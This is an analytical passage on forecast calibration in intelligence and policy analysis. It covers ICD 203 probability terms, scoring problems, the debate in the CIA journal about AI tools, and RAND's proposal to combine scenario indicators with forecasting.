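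Scoring only the forecasts that get a clear answer can give a misleading picture of calibration. Suppose an analyst makes 100 forecasts at 80%, and 20 of them never get a clear answer, which is about the proportion Mandel and Barnes found. If 64 of the other 80 events happened, the analyst looks perfectly calibrated. But the share of all 100 events that happened could be anywhere from 64% to 84%. The questions without clear answers may well be the harder ones, so analysts are probably more overconfident than the scored forecasts suggest.

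A useful warning can also prevent the event it describes. Suppose analysts warn of 100 attacks and correctly give each a 70% chance of happening if the government does nothing. If the government's response stops half of the attacks that would have happened, only 35 take place. The analysts then look overconfident, and a formula that lowered their forecasts to 35% would make the next warnings too weak. An AI system trained on such records could learn the same mistake. Agencies therefore need to record whether a forecast assumes that the government will respond.

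### What the American standard requires

Intelligence reports mostly express probabilities in words, so good numerical estimates can still lead to bad advice. Dhami (2018) notes that misreadings of phrases such as "likely" can compound when agencies build on one another's reports.

American agencies try to limit this with Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually shortened to ICD 203. McMahon (2024) traces it to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms:

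| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

Analysts must also explain the basis for their uncertainty, including gaps in the evidence and the assumptions behind a judgement. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, meaning future signs that would change the judgement. They may not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University paper, a deputy director of national intelligence ordered that the two be separated in some products in 2013, after senior readers complained. The change was added to the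 directive in 2015, but confusion continued.

These rules make reports clearer, but a term like "likely" still covers a wide range of probabilities. If a report calls one event "likely" and calls a second event "likely" if the first one happens, the chance of both is between 30% (0.55²) and 64% (0.8²). A reader who assumes the combined outcome is also "likely" could be badly wrong, even though the writer followed the directive.

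The wide bands could also cancel out the benefit of an AI tool. Suppose an analyst's well-calibrated probabilities are spread evenly between 55% and 80%, and readers take every "likely" to mean the midpoint, 67.5%. The lost detail adds 0.25² / 12, or about 0.005, to the average Brier score. That is more than three times the 0.0015 improvement that Tiwari and colleagues estimated an agency could get by combining a language model's forecasts with existing ones.

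These rules govern how analysts explain their uncertainty, so an analyst can follow all of them and still be badly calibrated. ICD 203 includes accuracy among its nine standards for good analysis. It tells analysts not to avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong, and notes that clear wording makes it possible to check accuracy later. But it describes no procedure for comparing analysts' probabilities with outcomes.

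Instead, agencies review samples of reports against the standards. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) questions whether different raters would agree and whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* recommends that agencies regularly monitor their forecasting quantitatively. The intelligence community's directive on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, refers readers back to ICD 203 for analytic bias.

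The CIA's planned AI coworkers could make the reviews less informative. Software can easily spot a missing indicator or a forbidden combination of terms, and it can add a plausible explanation of uncertainty if the analyst wrote none. If it corrects every draft before review, good and bad analysis will both score well on those points. The British ACH trial is a reason to take this risk seriously.

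### The debate in the CIA's journal

The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* has published both warnings about AI and calls for faster change. One warning, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), called generative AI applications "brittle, untested, and untrustworthy" and said it was irresponsible to rush them into sensitive systems. Of these criticisms, "untested" has held up best for classified work. Public tests have since found the best forecasting systems about level with leading human forecasters, but comparable results from secret analysis are still missing.

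According to a warning in the June 2026 issue, analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and busy analysts are particularly likely to do so. Fluent explanations can create an illusion of understanding, and a convincing but wrong hypothesis can spread as colleagues share drafts. Junior analysts may also learn less if they take their questions to a chatbot and talk less with a mentor.

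The experiments support part of this. People miss what an AI's advice leaves out, and they tend to follow confidence labels even when the labels are wrong. But AI users have not been consistently more overconfident than unaided people, and in several trials they underused good advice. The argument about mentors is harder to assess because no trial followed anyone for years. It could be the most serious of these concerns, since an analyst who never learned to judge evidence alone would be ill-equipped to overrule an AI.

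The remedies proposed in the warning include marking which parts of a report came from AI, using several models, protecting dissent and reviewing cases in which AI contributed to a mistake. Marking AI's contribution would help researchers measure its effect. To measure calibration, though, an agency would have to count the successes as well as the mistakes.

On the other side, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026) for redesigning the craft of intelligence around software. He proposes investments and policy changes, and warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices. Martin, writing under a pen name in *AI and expertise* (September 2026), begins from the point that intelligence is already a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or photograph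 its missiles, so they delegate both the watching and the interpreting.

The case for delegating search to software is stronger now than the case for delegating probabilities, because delegation is safest when the person delegating can check the result. An analyst can open a report that the software found and see whether it is relevant, but checking a 70% forecast takes many forecasts and a long wait. This difference matters even if analysis is delegation anyway and using software is not obviously a break with the past. It also matters even though most analysts have no published record, which makes it seem unfair to demand one from software.

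*Emergent Intelligence* (2025) would go further in reorganising the work. It proposes teams of people and machines that collect, analyse and distribute intelligence at the same time instead of in sequence. Continuous updating could improve accuracy, since the best tournament forecasters revised often. But there would be no obvious point at which a judgement became final, so the agency would need to save dated probabilities as it went. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests that well-designed AI tools could keep a searchable log of the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. Such a log would be valuable for scoring if it included probabilities and recorded the reasoning that actually led to the conclusion, which many of the tables in the British ACH trial did not record.

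Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, is more cautious in *Judgment Under Tempo*, another September 2026 article. He argues that platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make restraint harder, usually without causing an immediate error. This is plausible, and a good reason to score forecasts. If analysts drifted from saying 70% to saying 80% on the same evidence, no single report would look wrong, but a few hundred resolved forecasts could reveal the change.

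### RAND's proposal to join forecasting and structured techniques

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, published by the research institute RAND in May 2026, that agencies should add forecasting methods to the structured techniques they already use. These techniques include scenario planning, in which analysts describe several ways that events could develop, and red teaming, in which they argue from an opponent's point of view. Forecasting would add explicit probabilities and carefully designed questions.

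Suppose analysts describe three futures for a government: it survives, it shares power or it collapses. They give these probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. They then choose an indicator, such as restrictions on moving money abroad by June, and estimate its chance in each future:

| Future | Probability | Chance of restrictions | Probability if restrictions follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 60% | 20% | 34% |
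| Shares power | 30% | 50% | 43% |
| Collapses | 10% | 80% | 23% |

The overall chance of restrictions is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 35%. The agency can score this forecast in June, years before it learns what happens to the government. If the restrictions come, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the last column.

This would ease the problem of slow or missing outcomes, and it uses indicators that ICD 203 already calls for. It would not remove the problem, because analysts could be good at forecasting currency rules but poor at judging what those rules imply about a collapse. AI tools could suggest indicators and watch for them, much like the alarms that earlier forecasters used. Stebbins and colleagues present forecasting as a complement to existing techniques, which may make it easier for agencies to accept. The weak results for ACH are a reason to test whether the combination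 works better than forecasting alone before requiring it.

### Policy analysts

The trials are in some respects a better guide for policy analysts. These analysts mostly use public sources, so an AI system with web search can read nearly everything they read. People's tendency to overrule a more accurate model should therefore be more of a problem for them than for analysts with secret evidence. Statistics on prices, employment or migration also come out on a schedule, which allows regular feedback. Deception is less common, although lobbyists and governments publish some misleading figures.

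The harder part of policy work is estimating what a decision would change. Suppose an analyst gives a ceasefire a 30% chance if the government imposes sanctions and 20% if it does not. Only one of these forecasts can be checked, and no outcome can show whether the ten-point difference was right. Comparing past cases may not show this either, because governments tend to impose sanctions when a conflict is already going badly. A model that forecasts events accurately could still be poor at estimating the effects of policies. If a ministry can introduce a programme in some randomly chosen districts first, it can test both its analysts' and an AI's estimates much better.

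The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends crowd forecasts for predicting the impact of interventions. It quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, as saying that a one-point improvement in accuracy is worth tens of billions of dollars in decisions as costly as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such a gain is valuable only if it changes what the government does. For example, a minister who would act at any probability above 20% gains nothing when a forecast moves from 60% to 61%.

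Policy organisations therefore need to ask questions that bear on a decision. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, argues that officials have to attach values to outcomes as well as probabilities, and describes how a State Department bureau for narcotics and law enforcement used forecasting tournaments. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* presents a five-step method from RAND and Metaculus that brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. These participants concentrate on the factors that are most uncertain and matter most to the policy, and AI software can help draw a map connecting those factors to forecasting questions. If the software leaves an important factor off the map, nobody will forecast it, and even excellent calibration scores will not reveal the omission.
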